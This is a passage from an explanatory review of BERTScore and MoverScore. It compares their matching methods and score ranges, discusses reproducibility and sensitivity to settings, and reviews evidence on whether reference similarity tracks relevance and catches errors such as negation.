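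Without the constraints, the lowest-cost flow would move nothing. If only the reference's constraint applied, all of each reference token's weight would go to the nearest candidate token, and the cost would be (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 0.233, which is 1 minus BERTScore's recall. Adding irrelevant text to the candidate would then not raise the cost, because no weight would have to go there. If only the candidate's constraint applied, the cost would be 0.15, or 1 minus precision, and omissions would not raise it. With both constraints, a single calculation penalises additions and omissions, whereas BERTScore calculates precision and recall separately and then combines them.

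The two metrics can score repetition differently. If the reference were "A B", the candidate were "A B B B", and repeating B didn't change its embedding, every token would have a perfect match and BERTScore would be 1. In MoverScore, B would hold three quarters of the candidate's weight but only half of the reference's, so a quarter of the weight would have to move between A and B, which would lower the score. In practice, the embeddings of the repeated tokens would differ somewhat, so BERTScore would be slightly below 1.

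MoverScore also has versions that match larger units. One matches pairs of adjacent words, embedding each pair as the idf-weighted sum of its two word vectors. Another represents each whole sentence as one vector, so the score is the distance between the two sentence vectors. The sentence version did worse than the word version in translation, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that compressing a sentence into one vector loses important information.

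### How much the matching method matters

Zhao and colleagues prove that BERTScore's precision and recall are each a mover distance without the optimization. For recall, the flow sends an equal amount from every reference token to its best match only. Multiplying these flows by the similarities gives 1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.767, as before. Unlike with a usual distance, a larger total is better, because the "costs" in the proof are similarities. The flow also breaks MoverScore's rule that each candidate token must receive an amount equal to its weight. Candidate token 1 receives 1/3 and candidate token 2 receives 2/3, although each has a weight of 1/2.

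Zhao and colleagues describe BERTScore's matching as hard, or one-to-one, and MoverScore's as soft, or many-to-one. These labels are loose, since BERTScore can also match several tokens to the same one. Unlike BERTScore, MoverScore can split a token's weight among several others and limits how much weight each token can receive.

That addition makes very little difference to agreement with human ratings. Zhao and colleagues applied both kinds of matching to the same BERT layer and scored English translations from Czech, German, Finnish and Latvian. The segment-level Pearson correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four languages, was 0.7175 for the least-cost flow and 0.7173 for BERTScore's F1. They attribute the small difference to contextual embeddings, which already carry information about the whole sentence and so soften the hard matches. Matching in both directions does help,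 since recall alone averaged 0.695 and precision alone 0.704.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger ablation on seven languages, adding MoverScore's other features one at a time and trying both kinds of matching at each stage. The table shows the average segment-level correlations. "NLI model" means a version of BERT trained further on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

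| Features | Least-cost flow | Best match (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| idf weights | 0.712 | 0.717 |
| idf weights, NLI model | 0.726 | 0.732 |
| idf weights, NLI model, power means | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| All of these, without punctuation and later word pieces | 0.737 | 0.739 |

The best match is slightly ahead in every row, and the NLI model helps both methods. So MoverScore's original lead over BERTScore (0.743 to 0.719 on the same seven languages) came mostly from features that BERTScore can also use.

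Each team tested its own metric against a rival, so a later reproduction is useful. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) gave both metrics the same standard BERT model, and both averaged 0.718 across the seven languages. On data from three other years of the WMT competition, BERTScore led by 0.004 to 0.010. The result is more convincing because it counts against an earlier claim by Eger, who is also one of MoverScore's authors.

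BERTScore and MoverScore are similarly accurate, but BERTScore is simpler. It needs only the largest value in each row and column of the similarity matrix, while MoverScore must solve an optimization problem for every pair of texts. Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 pairs a second with BERTScore on a single consumer graphics card.

### Why raw BERTScores crowd together

Zhang and colleagues suggest that raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range because of the geometry of the embeddings. In a simple model, every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a component that all tokens share and a component of its own, at right angles to all other components. If the shared component makes up 80% of the squared length, any two tokens have a cosine of 0.8, however unrelated they are. Counting only each token's best match raises scores further, because even an unrelated sentence will have some token that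 is closer than the rest.

Raw BERTScore values depend on the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues report a raw F1 of 0.867 for an English-to-German system and 0.943 for a German-to-English system. These scores aren't comparable because the German and English outputs were scored with different embedding models. After rescaling, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.656 and 0.664. Solving the rescaling formula for the baseline b gives about 0.61 for the German output and 0.83 for the English output.

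Within one set-up, the narrow range of scores does not affect rankings. Rescaling subtracts one constant from every score and divides the result by another, so the order of the texts and all three correlation coefficients stay the same. However, users should rescale F1 directly, because rescaling precision and recall first and then combining them can change the order of the texts. In the toy example, that method gives 0.31 instead of 0.35. Rounding raw scores can also hide real differences, because with a baseline of 0.83, a raw gap of 0.01 is a rescaled gap of 0.06.

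*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark for continuing children's picture books, shows the narrow range in practice. It tested 32 system configurations. Each system was given one page and a description of the next, and had to produce the next page's narration, illustration and a line of speech. The benchmark used raw BERTScore to compare the generated narration with the original, and three LLM judges to rate it on criteria such as continuity with the story.

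| Score for narration, 32 configurations | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, on a ten-point scale | 8.02 | 9.08 |
| Average of three LLM judges | 3.30 | 9.39 |

The judges' scores span a range almost six times as wide as BERTScore's, but the two orderings are similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a lower Pearson correlation of 0.54. Some of the disagreement comes from length. The real narrations average 107 characters, while the largest models wrote more than 200. The judges rated these long narrations highly, but their length raised BERTScore only a little, which would make sense if the extra words lacked close matches and lowered precision. Hyeon and colleagues partly agree with the BERTScore results, because a children's book should be concise.

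The 0.70 measures agreement with other language models, not with people. It is also weaker evidence than 32 data points would suggest, because many of the configurations share a text-writing model. They combine 13 such models with various image and speech generators.

The narrow range causes trouble when someone averages BERTScore with other scores. Hyeon and colleagues' overall score is the plain mean of seven measures, one of which is raw BERTScore. The gap between the best and worst BERTScore changes that mean by only 0.15 points, while the gap between the best and worst judge rating changes it by 0.87. If the software used RoBERTa-large, the model Zhang and colleagues recommend for English, with a baseline of about 0.83, rescaling would have spread the BERTScores from about −1.7 to 4.6, a range as wide as the judges'. The order on BERTScore alone would stay the same, but BERTScore would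 have had about six times as much influence on the overall ranking.

### Model, layer and preprocessing

The choice of embedding model matters much more than the matching method. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same seven languages, BERTScore's average segment-level correlation was 0.66 with the smaller XLNet model, 0.71 with standard BERT and 0.76 with RoBERTa-large. Further training on the NLI task improved the results, but training BERT to recognize paraphrases lowered its average from 0.71 to 0.69, even though that skill seems useful for comparing a text with a reference.

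The best layer varies too. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on translation data from 2016 and found that middle layers usually work better than the last ones. They chose layer 9 of 12 for standard BERT, 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large and 7 of 24 for the larger XLNet. MoverScore's power means combine several layers, which avoids having to choose one but doesn't improve much on a well-chosen layer. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 0.726 for layer 10 alone and 0.725 for the power means of five layers.

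A BERTScore is therefore hard to interpret without its settings. The BERTScore software produces a code, such as "roberta-large_L17_version=0.2.0", that gives the model, layer and software version. Even the paper that introduced BERTScore shows why this code is useful. For the German-to-English system above, Zhang and colleagues name standard BERT as the model in their text, but the code in their footnote gives RoBERTa-large. A reader also needs to know whether the user turned on idf weighting and rescaling, which that version of the code leaves out.

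MoverScore has no such code, and Chen and colleagues had more difficulty reproducing its results. On the 2017 translation data, they matched five of the seven published correlations exactly, but Finnish fell from 0.835 to 0.821 and Latvian from 0.746 to 0.717. The MoverScore team told them privately that it had used different preprocessing for those two languages, which neither the paper nor the released code mentions. Chen and colleagues could reproduce the summarization results, but their correlations for image captions and for text from structured data were 13% and 28% lower than the published ones. They add that these gaps could be due to a mistake of their own, since the original evaluation scripts were not available.

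Chen and colleagues found worse problems in the evaluations of two later metrics. The paper that introduced BaryScore, a 2021 relative of MoverScore, reported correlations for MoverScore about 0.04 to 0.06 lower than they obtained, which made the new metric look better by comparison. The evaluation of SentSim, a reference-free metric that builds partly on BERTScore, used the wrong column of a data file, so it correlated SentSim's scores with the translation model's own confidence instead of human ratings. With the correct column, SentSim's correlation for English to German dropped from 0.48 to 0.06, and its average over seven language pairs fell below the baselines it had seemed to beat.

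Chen and colleagues then varied MoverScore's settings one at a time and measured how much its segment-level correlations changed. The table gives the standard deviation of the correlations as a percentage of their mean for settings with several options, and the percentage change in correlation for settings that are either on or off. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of".

| Setting | Usual effect | Larger effects |
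|---|---|---|
| Removing stopwords (none, or one of three lists) | 2–4% | Over 10% for Russian in 2017 |
| Turning idf weighting off | Under 5% | A fall of over 35% for German to English in 2019 |
| Texts used to calculate idf | Under 1% | Over 4.5% for English to German |
| Treatment of word pieces | Under 2% | Over 4% for Turkish and Russian |
| Removing punctuation | Under 1% | Over 3% for English to Turkish |

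The 35% fall is less dramatic than it looks, because the correlation started at only about 0.22. Still, several of these effects are larger than the difference between the two matching methods. They are especially large for languages with many word endings, such as Turkish and Russian, because BERT splits their words into more pieces and MoverScore normally keeps only the first. MoverScore's default treatment of punctuation and word pieces was the best option for English but for only 2 of the 16 test sets in other languages. The original MoverScore results covered only English.

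BERTScore calculates idf weights from the references alone, so every system in a test gets the same weights. MoverScore's original set-up also uses the candidates, so the same candidate and reference can get a different score when the other texts in the batch change. This matters when comparing MoverScore results across papers.

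## Whether similarity to a reference tracks relevance

Researchers often report BERTScore or MoverScore as a measure of relevance, although neither program sees the question, article or picture that the text is supposed to address. The score can therefore reflect relevance only by way of the reference. The case for reading it that way has three premises:

1. The references represent the good answers, so a candidate that resembles them contains what it should, and one that doesn't is missing something.
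2. Similarity between embeddings measures shared meaning.
3. If one candidate scores higher than another, people also rate it as more relevant.

Researchers who have human relevance ratings can check directly whether a metric's scores agree with them. Most users turn to a metric because they have no such ratings, so they must infer relevance from similarity to a reference. That inference depends on the quality of the references and the embeddings.

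### The original validation studies

The evidence that made these metrics popular dates from 2019 and covers systems from 2008 to 2018. Zhao and colleagues compared MoverScore with BERTScore and overlap metrics on several tasks, including translation, summarization and image captioning. The translations came from the 2017 WMT competition, with seven language pairs into English and one reference per sentence. The summaries came from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), where 57 systems in 2008 and 55 in 2009 summarized groups of ten news articles, with four references per group. The captions came from 12 systems in a 2015 contest on COCO, a collection of photographs with about five human captions each. The table gives Pearson correlations, calculated across individual texts for translations and summaries and across systems for captions.

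| Texts and human rating | Overlap metric | BERTScore | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations 2017, quality | 0.610 (METEOR++) | 0.719 | 0.743 |
| Summaries 2008, responsiveness | 0.703 (ROUGE-1) | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| Summaries 2008, Pyramid | 0.747 (ROUGE-1) | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| Summaries 2009, responsiveness | 0.704 (ROUGE-1) | 0.739 | 0.754 |
| Summaries 2009, Pyramid | 0.808 (ROUGE-1) | 0.823 | 0.831 |
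| Captions 2015, share at least as good as a human's | 0.606 (METEOR) | 0.809 (recall) | 0.813 |

MoverScore's gain over word-overlap metrics is large for translation and small for summaries. On the translations, its correlation is 0.133 higher than that of METEOR++, an extension of METEOR. On summary responsiveness, it is only 0.033 higher than ROUGE-1's in 2008 and 0.050 higher in 2009. ROUGE-2 came closer in 2009, with a correlation of 0.727. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exact matching suits these summaries because they are largely extractive, meaning the systems copied sentences from the articles.

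None of these ratings measures relevance alone. The translation rating covers overall quality. Responsiveness combines content with linguistic quality, so a summary with the right facts in bad English scores lower. The Pyramid score comes closest to relevance in the sense of coverage, because it counts how many important pieces of content from the references appear in the summary. MoverScore's correlation with the Pyramid score is only 0.013 higher than ROUGE-1's in 2008 and 0.023 higher in 2009. High correlations are also easier to get with the Pyramid score, since the raters and the metrics use the same references.

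In translation, BERTScore improves on BLEU mostly in judging single sentences. On the 2018 WMT data, Zhang and colleagues report segment-level Kendall correlations with human scores that average 0.365 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.234 for BLEU across seven language pairs into English. At the system level, BLEU already correlated with human scores at 0.97 or more for six of the seven pairs, which left little room for improvement.

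The caption results depend heavily on which version of BERTScore the researcher picks. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of 12 systems, recall correlated at 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. F1, the version they recommend for translation, correlated at only 0.322, and precision at −0.105. With so few systems the estimates are rough (the 95% interval is about 0.64 to 0.97 for recall and −0.31 to 0.76 for F1), but a user who had followed the advice for translation would have chosen a poor metric for captions. One plausible reason for the difference is that people mention different things in the same photograph. A caption that adds a true detail loses precision if no reference mentions it, while a short, vague caption is not penalized this way. LEIC, a trained metric, had the highest correlation in the test, 0.939. It takes the picture as an input,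 so it can check the caption against the picture itself. However, its developers had optimized it for the COCO data, so the comparison is not quite fair.

### How good the references are

The fullest test of these metrics on summaries comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. They took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection and the summaries that 16 neural systems of 2017 to 2019 had written for them. Three experts, all of whom had written papers on summarization, and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

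- Relevance is the selection of important content from the article. The instructions told raters to penalize redundant and excess information.
- Consistency is factual agreement with the article.
- Coherence is how well the sentences fit together.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.

The experts also rated the references, which averaged 3.77 for relevance. Ten of the 17 sets of system summaries in the published table scored higher, including those of LEAD-3 (4.14), a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. The best system, a version of Pegasus, averaged 4.27. Fabbri and colleagues found that many references contained extraneous material, such as links or an invitation to click for more football news, and the experts marked them down for it. Many were also bullet-point summaries joined together, which made them less coherent.

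One system's summaries can therefore be closer to these references than another's but less relevant. In Fabbri and colleagues' table of automatic scores, Improve-abs has a higher BERTScore than LEAD-3 (0.383 versus 0.374). The experts gave Improve-abs a relevance rating of 3.15, the lowest of any system and almost a point below LEAD-3.

This may be a fault of one dataset, since better references do seem to help. *The illusion of a perfect metric*, a 2025 review by Oliva and colleagues, describes a study of GPT-3's news summaries in which ROUGE-L agreed better with ratings of faithfulness after references by freelance writers replaced the standard ones. Embedding-based metrics also depend less than ROUGE on who wrote the reference. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew references at random from the human summaries of each document, ranked the systems each time, and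 measured how well the rankings agreed. With one reference per document, the BLEU and ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs of rankings were even negatively correlated. The more meaning-based metrics gave steadier rankings, though a steady ranking can still be wrong.

Even a well-written reference can't suit every reader, because readers want different things. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines, where a biomedical researcher wants the methods and statistics and a family doctor wants to know what to tell patients. An excellent summary for the doctor would score low against a reference written for the researcher. Writing the reference for the intended reader would solve this, but standard collections such as CNN/DailyMail don't identify that reader.

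A low similarity score is weaker evidence of irrelevance in tasks with many acceptable answers, such as replying to hate speech, than in translation. The candidate may be a good reply that differs from the reference. A high score is more informative, because a candidate that really has the same meaning as a relevant reference must also be relevant.

### Whether similar embeddings mean the same thing

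Words with different meanings, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", can appear in similar contexts and so get similar embeddings. Two texts on the same topic can therefore look similar even when they make different claims, and a negation or a wrong date may barely change the similarity score.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best early evidence in the metrics' favor. They tested whether the metrics score paraphrases higher than other sentence pairs. They used ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, then a harder set in which swapped words change the meaning, as when "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York". The figures below are the probability that a random paraphrase outscores a random non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is chance.

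| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |

BERTScore is hardly better than METEOR on the ordinary pairs but much better on the swapped ones, where the overlap metrics perform close to chance. So contextual embeddings capture something about who did what to whom, but not reliably, since BERTScore still ranks the wrong pair first nearly a third of the time.

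Cachola and colleagues changed texts in ways that should or shouldn't affect a measure of content. In one test, a language model made summaries of scientific papers longer without adding information. BERTScore and all the overlap metrics fell at every step, but the reported rank correlation (−1.0) shows only the direction of the change, so the falls could have been tiny. In another test, they added up to five sentences from unrelated documents, which should lower the score. ROUGE-1 and BLEU fell each time, but the correlation for BERTScore was undefined, which Cachola and colleagues count as a failure. A correlation is undefined only if the scores are constant or missing, and BERTScore is unlikely to stay exactly constant as irrelevant sentences are added. A fault in the calculation therefore seems at least as likely as a real failure of the metric.

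### What SummEval found about relevance

Fabbri and colleagues compared the metrics with the experts' scores, averaged by system, using 11 references per article to compute the metrics. The table shows Kendall correlations for some of the metrics. The chrF metric measures overlap in runs of characters instead of words.

| Metric | Relevance | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
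| BERTScore, F1 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.16 | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| MoverScore | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| METEOR | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

These results give some support for reading the two embedding-based metrics, BERTScore's F1 and MoverScore, as relevance scores. Both correlate better with relevance than with any of the other three qualities, whereas ROUGE-1 correlates better with consistency and fluency than with relevance.

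The agreement with the experts is modest. The coefficients are consistent with a comparison of 17 systems, which form 136 pairs. chrF, which does not measure meaning, orders 108 of those pairs as the experts do, compared with 97 for BERTScore's F1, 96 for ROUGE-1, 88 for MoverScore, and about 68 expected by chance. With 17 systems, a Kendall coefficient must be above roughly 0.35 to differ significantly from zero, and MoverScore's is below that.

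Fabbri and colleagues also calculated what share of the word pairs in each summary were repeats, and this even simpler measure does about as well as BERTScore. It has a correlation of −0.46 with relevance, so preferring the less repetitive system gives the experts' order for 99 of the 136 pairs of systems, without using a reference. The instruction to penalize redundancy probably explains part of this. A metric could therefore correlate with these relevance ratings to some extent just by detecting repetitive systems.

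Fabbri and colleagues attribute the low correlations to relevance being subjective and hard to rate consistently. The experts' agreement was only 0.41 in the first round, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.71 after they rechecked the cases where they differed most, with each other's scores in view, but they still disagreed most on relevance and coherence. The crowdworkers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports agreement of about zero when annotators used SummEval's four criteria, and dropped relevance and fluency as a result.

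This is a good defense against poor results on single summaries, where noise in the ratings limits how well any metric can agree with them. It is less convincing for the table above, because each system's relevance score there is an average over 100 articles and three experts.

### Summaries by newer systems

SummEval's systems predate current language models, and in studies since then the metrics have mostly agreed less with human ratings. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues in which people preferred GPT-3's news summaries but reference-based metrics gave the opposite ranking. In *References Matter*, students rated four language models and put Claude 3.5 slightly ahead of human writers for coherence and fluency. Casola and colleagues report weak or no correlation between the metrics and these ratings, and the best metric depended on the quality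 being rated and the number of references.

Range restriction accounts for some of the weak correlation. The four models' average relevance ratings ranged only from 4.07 to 4.26, and the human summaries averaged 4.22. This is a fair defense of the metric, but it doesn't much help a developer, who usually wants to compare two good systems.

However, range restriction can't explain the negative correlation Goyal and colleagues found, because it pushes correlations toward zero, not below it. A more likely cause is that the references were CNN/DailyMail bullet points, which older systems had trained on and learned to imitate. GPT-3 wrote in its own style, and readers preferred it.

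Another problem is that current chatbots tend to surround an answer with introductions and offers of further help, which affect automatic scores more than human judgments. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic language models, compared the two across many kinds of task. BERTScore correlated better with human judgments than ROUGE and BLEU did, but the correlations for all three were low on average and varied widely between tasks. They generally improved when a language model first extracted the answer from the rest of the output.

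Cachola and colleagues come closest to testing whether a text meets a reader's need. They recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who submitted questions from their own work. For each question, two language models each summarized relevant research twice, once with a description of the reader and once without, and the volunteer picked the best of the four summaries in a knockout tournament. Both the traditional metrics and the LLM judges agreed poorly with these choices. The pool of readers is small, and because each choice reflects one person's need on one occasion, agreement between readers can't be used to check the choices.

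### An exception in German law

Word overlap did well in a study of German law exams, where one might expect meaning to matter most. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested language models on these exams, in which the writer has to work through a case and argue for a result. Legal experts graded 45 of the answers without knowing who or what had written them, with three experts scoring each answer out of 100. The 45 covered 15 cases, each with one answer by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model.

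The study also includes a simpler embedding method, which turns each whole answer into a single vector and takes its cosine similarity with the reference's vector. The headline figures are 0.70 for BLEU and 0.32 for this method, but they cover different sets of answers because Nagl and colleagues did not have every score for every answer. The second column below covers only the 15 answers by language models, which have all the scores. The last two columns use grades from an LLM judge on much larger sets.

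| Metric (Pearson correlation) | Human grades, all available answers | Human grades, same 15 answers | LLM judge, about 6,960 long answers | LLM judge, 6,365 short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 (45 answers) | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 (45) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.72 (45) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 (15) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 (22) | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
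| Whole-answer embedding | 0.32 (22) | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Fifteen answers are too few to establish that BLEU is better than BERTScore, because their 95% intervals (about 0.29 to 0.89 and 0.11 to 0.85) overlap almost completely. The gap between MoverScore (0.60 to 0.95) and the whole-answer embedding (roughly −0.5 to 0.5) is harder to attribute to chance. The order is similar on the larger set of long answers, with ROUGE and MoverScore ahead, BERTScore behind the overlap metrics, and the whole-answer embedding last.

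Nagl and colleagues attribute the success of word overlap to how German law students write. An answer must cite particular statutes and follow a fixed sequence of rule, definition, application and result, so two good answers will share many exact phrases. A paragraph number is either right or wrong, so an embedding that represents neighboring paragraphs of the civil code as similar loses useful information.

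Length may have hurt the embedding methods too. Average answer length on these 15 cases ranged from about 700 to 2,400 words across models, and standard BERT accepts only 512 tokens. Methods that use a single vector also have to compress the whole argument into it, which fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that matching whole-sentence vectors works worse than matching words. Neither point explains why MoverScore did so much better than BERTScore, when the two are usually almost tied. MoverScore's advantage may not be general, because it has the lowest correlation in the table on the short answers.

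The human grades are somewhat biased toward reference-based metrics, because the reviewers could see the same reference solution that the metrics use. The grades also cover much more than relevance. Identifying the legal issues, the criterion closest to relevance, is worth 10 of the 100 points, while getting the right result is worth 20.

The embedding-based metrics look better at ranking whole systems. On the long answers from published exams, BERTScore's ranking of the 12 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the LLM judge's, the highest of any metric. The models' average grades ranged from 36 to 62, so they were easier to rank than four equally good summarizers.

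### How far the results vary

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on translations, captions and paraphrases, but not on summaries. It still appeared in 44% of the recent summarization papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed for *References Matter*. It therefore matters in practice whether a good result on one task carries over to another, and the evidence collected in *The illusion of a perfect metric* gives little reason to expect that it will.

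The version of ROUGE that best matches human ratings has varied between datasets. In 2013, Rankel and colleagues found that ROUGE-4 was the best version for news summaries and ROUGE-1 the worst. In 2016, Cohan and Goharian found that longer n-grams, especially runs of three words, worked better for scientific articles. A year later, Peyrard and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 was best on another dataset. Embedding-based metrics are no more predictable. In 2020, Bhandari and colleagues compared both kinds on several summarization datasets and found that the best metric depended on the dataset. They also found that agreement with people was better for documents that are easy to summarize and declined as the summaries moved further from the article's wording, even though embeddings were meant to help with such summaries.

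Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In 2009, Reiter and Belz compared overlap metrics with human ratings of computer-written weather forecasts, and most of the metrics agreed better with non-experts than with experts. This is a problem for anyone using a metric in a specialist field, where the experts' opinion presumably matters most.

Researchers disagree about whether overlap metrics measure content or language better. Stent and colleagues concluded in 2005 that automatic metrics measured adequacy better than fluency, while Reiter and Belz found that most metrics tracked fluency more closely than accuracy. SummEval's results for ROUGE-1 are closer to Reiter and Belz's, with a higher correlation for fluency than for relevance. Oliva and colleagues recommend choosing metrics to suit the task, but a published correlation is only a rough guide unless the texts, references and raters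 resemble the user's own.

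## Errors that embedding similarity misses

A metric can agree well with human ratings and still miss a serious kind of error if that error is rare in the rated texts. If two translations in a hundred wrongly drop a "not", ignoring negation barely lowers a metric's correlation with human ratings. Researchers test for such gaps by damaging a good text in one known way and comparing its scores before and after.

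### What a controlled test shows

Hanna and Bojar (2021) argue in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* that a correlation gives little information about when and why a metric departs from human judgment. A controlled test gives more because it changes only one thing about the text. It also lets researchers study errors that real systems seldom make.

Whether a metric passes this kind of test depends on the criterion. Suppose inserting a "not" lowers a score from 1.00 to 0.97. The metric passes if the score only has to fall. It may fail if the negated text must also score below a correct paraphrase, which is a more realistic requirement because good candidates rarely copy the reference word for word. It will almost certainly fail if the score must fall as much as a human rating does.

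### Why one wrong word barely changes the score

BERTScore averages over all the tokens in a text, so one wrong token can lower the score only slightly. The wrong token also usually gets partial credit, since words such as "increased" and "decreased" occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings.

Embedding similarity can score a sentence with the opposite meaning above a correct paraphrase. Suppose, using invented similarities, that a candidate copies a 20-token reference but adds "not". If each copied token has a similarity of 0.98 and the best match to "not" has 0.50, recall is 0.98, precision is (20 × 0.98 + 0.50)/21 = 0.957, and F1 is 0.968. For a correct paraphrase in which 15 tokens match at 0.95 and five synonyms match at 0.80, precision, recall and F1 are all (15 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.80)/20 = 0.913. In a text ten times as long, adding "not" would lower F1 by about a tenth as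 much.

Weighting tokens by rarity makes embedding metrics more likely to miss negation, because "not" is common and gets a low weight. The weighting should help more with names and numbers, which are rarer. MoverScore uses these weights by default and has the same difficulty with negation, since moving a small weight a short distance adds little to the total distance.

Contextual embeddings could help a metric detect negation if adding "not" greatly changed the vectors of the surrounding words. Hanna and Bojar cite earlier studies in which BERT was insensitive to negation in some settings, represented numbers imprecisely and handled names unreliably. They caution that BERTScore may not share these weaknesses, because those studies used BERT in other ways.

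### Tests from 2019 to 2022

The paper that introduced BERTScore gave an early example of these errors in a test with swapped words. The test used questions from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. BERTScore scored 0.685, well ahead of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, but CharacTER, which counts character edits and uses no embeddings, scored 0.650. With only 667 examples, BERTScore's lead over CharacTER could be chance.

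Zhang and colleagues also report that a BERT model trained to recognize paraphrases using only ordinary question pairs scored 0.963 on such pairs but 0.351 on the swapped ones, which is worse than guessing. After training on swapped pairs as well, it reached 0.831 on them. BERT can therefore learn much of the distinction, but comparing its embeddings token by token captures only part of it.

Hanna and Bojar tested whether BERTScore rates a good paraphrase above a bad translation. Each German sentence in their main dataset has two good English translations and one or two bad ones. One good translation serves as the reference, and BERTScore passes if it scores the other good one above every bad one. For one sentence, the good translations are "I focused" and "I've been concentrating", and a bad one is "I've focused me". If "I focused" is the reference, the bad translation repeats its main word,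 while the other good translation doesn't.

BERTScore scored the good translation above every bad one in 75.5% of the examples, against 36.2% for BLEU. Random scores would succeed about 38% of the time, since 71% of the examples had two bad translations, so BLEU did no better than chance. BERTScore was right every time on ambiguous words and multiword expressions, where a mistake usually produces an obviously wrong content word. Its accuracy was only 42.9% for function words, such as "of" and "which", and 40.0% for punctuation. It reached 85.7% on names and terminology, where BERT's weaknesses might lead one to expect trouble. The categories are small, though. Hanna and Bojar kept any with at least five examples, so the 40.0% for punctuation may mean two out of five.

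Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared the size of the drop with human opinion. They wrote 34 templates for changing texts across six tasks, and 15 computer science graduates rated how far each template would alter the meaning. With human ratings h and metric scores f both on a scale from 0 to 1, the deviation is

s = (h(damaged) − h(original)) − (f(damaged) − f(original))

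One template changes "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". Suppose the human rating fell from 1 to 0.2 and the metric's score fell from 1 to 0.95. Then s, the change in the human rating minus the change in the metric's score, would be −0.8 − (−0.05) = −0.75. If both fell equally, s would be 0.

BERTScore, MoverScore and the trained metric BLEURT were among the best of the 25 metrics by ordinary correlation with human ratings. But in translation, the scores of all three differed substantially from human ratings when the text was changed by adding a negation or by substituting an antonym, a different name or a different number. BERTScore did better on harmless changes, and its score stayed high when numerals were written as words or when the candidate was a different correct answer.

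This formula penalizes any metric with a narrow score range. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that such a metric generally shows small changes, whatever the error. The human ratings are also coarse, because the annotators rated each template once instead of rating each damaged sentence. Neither objection applies to Hanna and Bojar's test, which depends only on the order of the scores.

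In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the easiest standard, which only requires a metric's score to fall when the text is damaged. They designed ten tests of fluency, eight of consistency and a few others. For summarization, they took 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, treated the original reference summary as the candidate, and used ten other human summaries as references. They damaged the candidates in increasing steps and failed any metric whose average score did not fall steadily.

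BERTScore passed most of these tests, and negation is not listed among its failures. This is compatible with Sai and colleagues' findings, because a score can fall with every error but by far too little.

BERTScore's precision and F1 failed a test in which He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries. Recall dropped, as it should, but precision rose and cancelled the loss in F1. He and colleagues suggest that summaries of the same article are most alike in their opening sentences, so cutting the end leaves the part that matches best. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also failed this test, so the problem is not limited to embeddings. Every metric passed on single-sentence translations, where the candidate and reference were very similar.

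Recall failed in its own way when the candidate copied the source text, presumably because a whole article contains a close match for almost anything in a summary of it. He et al. advise users to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight than precision in F1.

### False conclusions and wrong answers from current models

Two benchmarks from 2026 show the problem in text by newer language models. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) used 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It gave seven language models the abstracts of those studies and had each model write the overall conclusion. In another run, it altered the evidence rather than the finished text by reversing the factual claims in the abstracts, and the models turned the false claims into coherent false conclusions.

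Ha and colleagues compared both sets of conclusions with the published ones, using BERTScore and a panel of three LLM judges that scored from 0 to 5.

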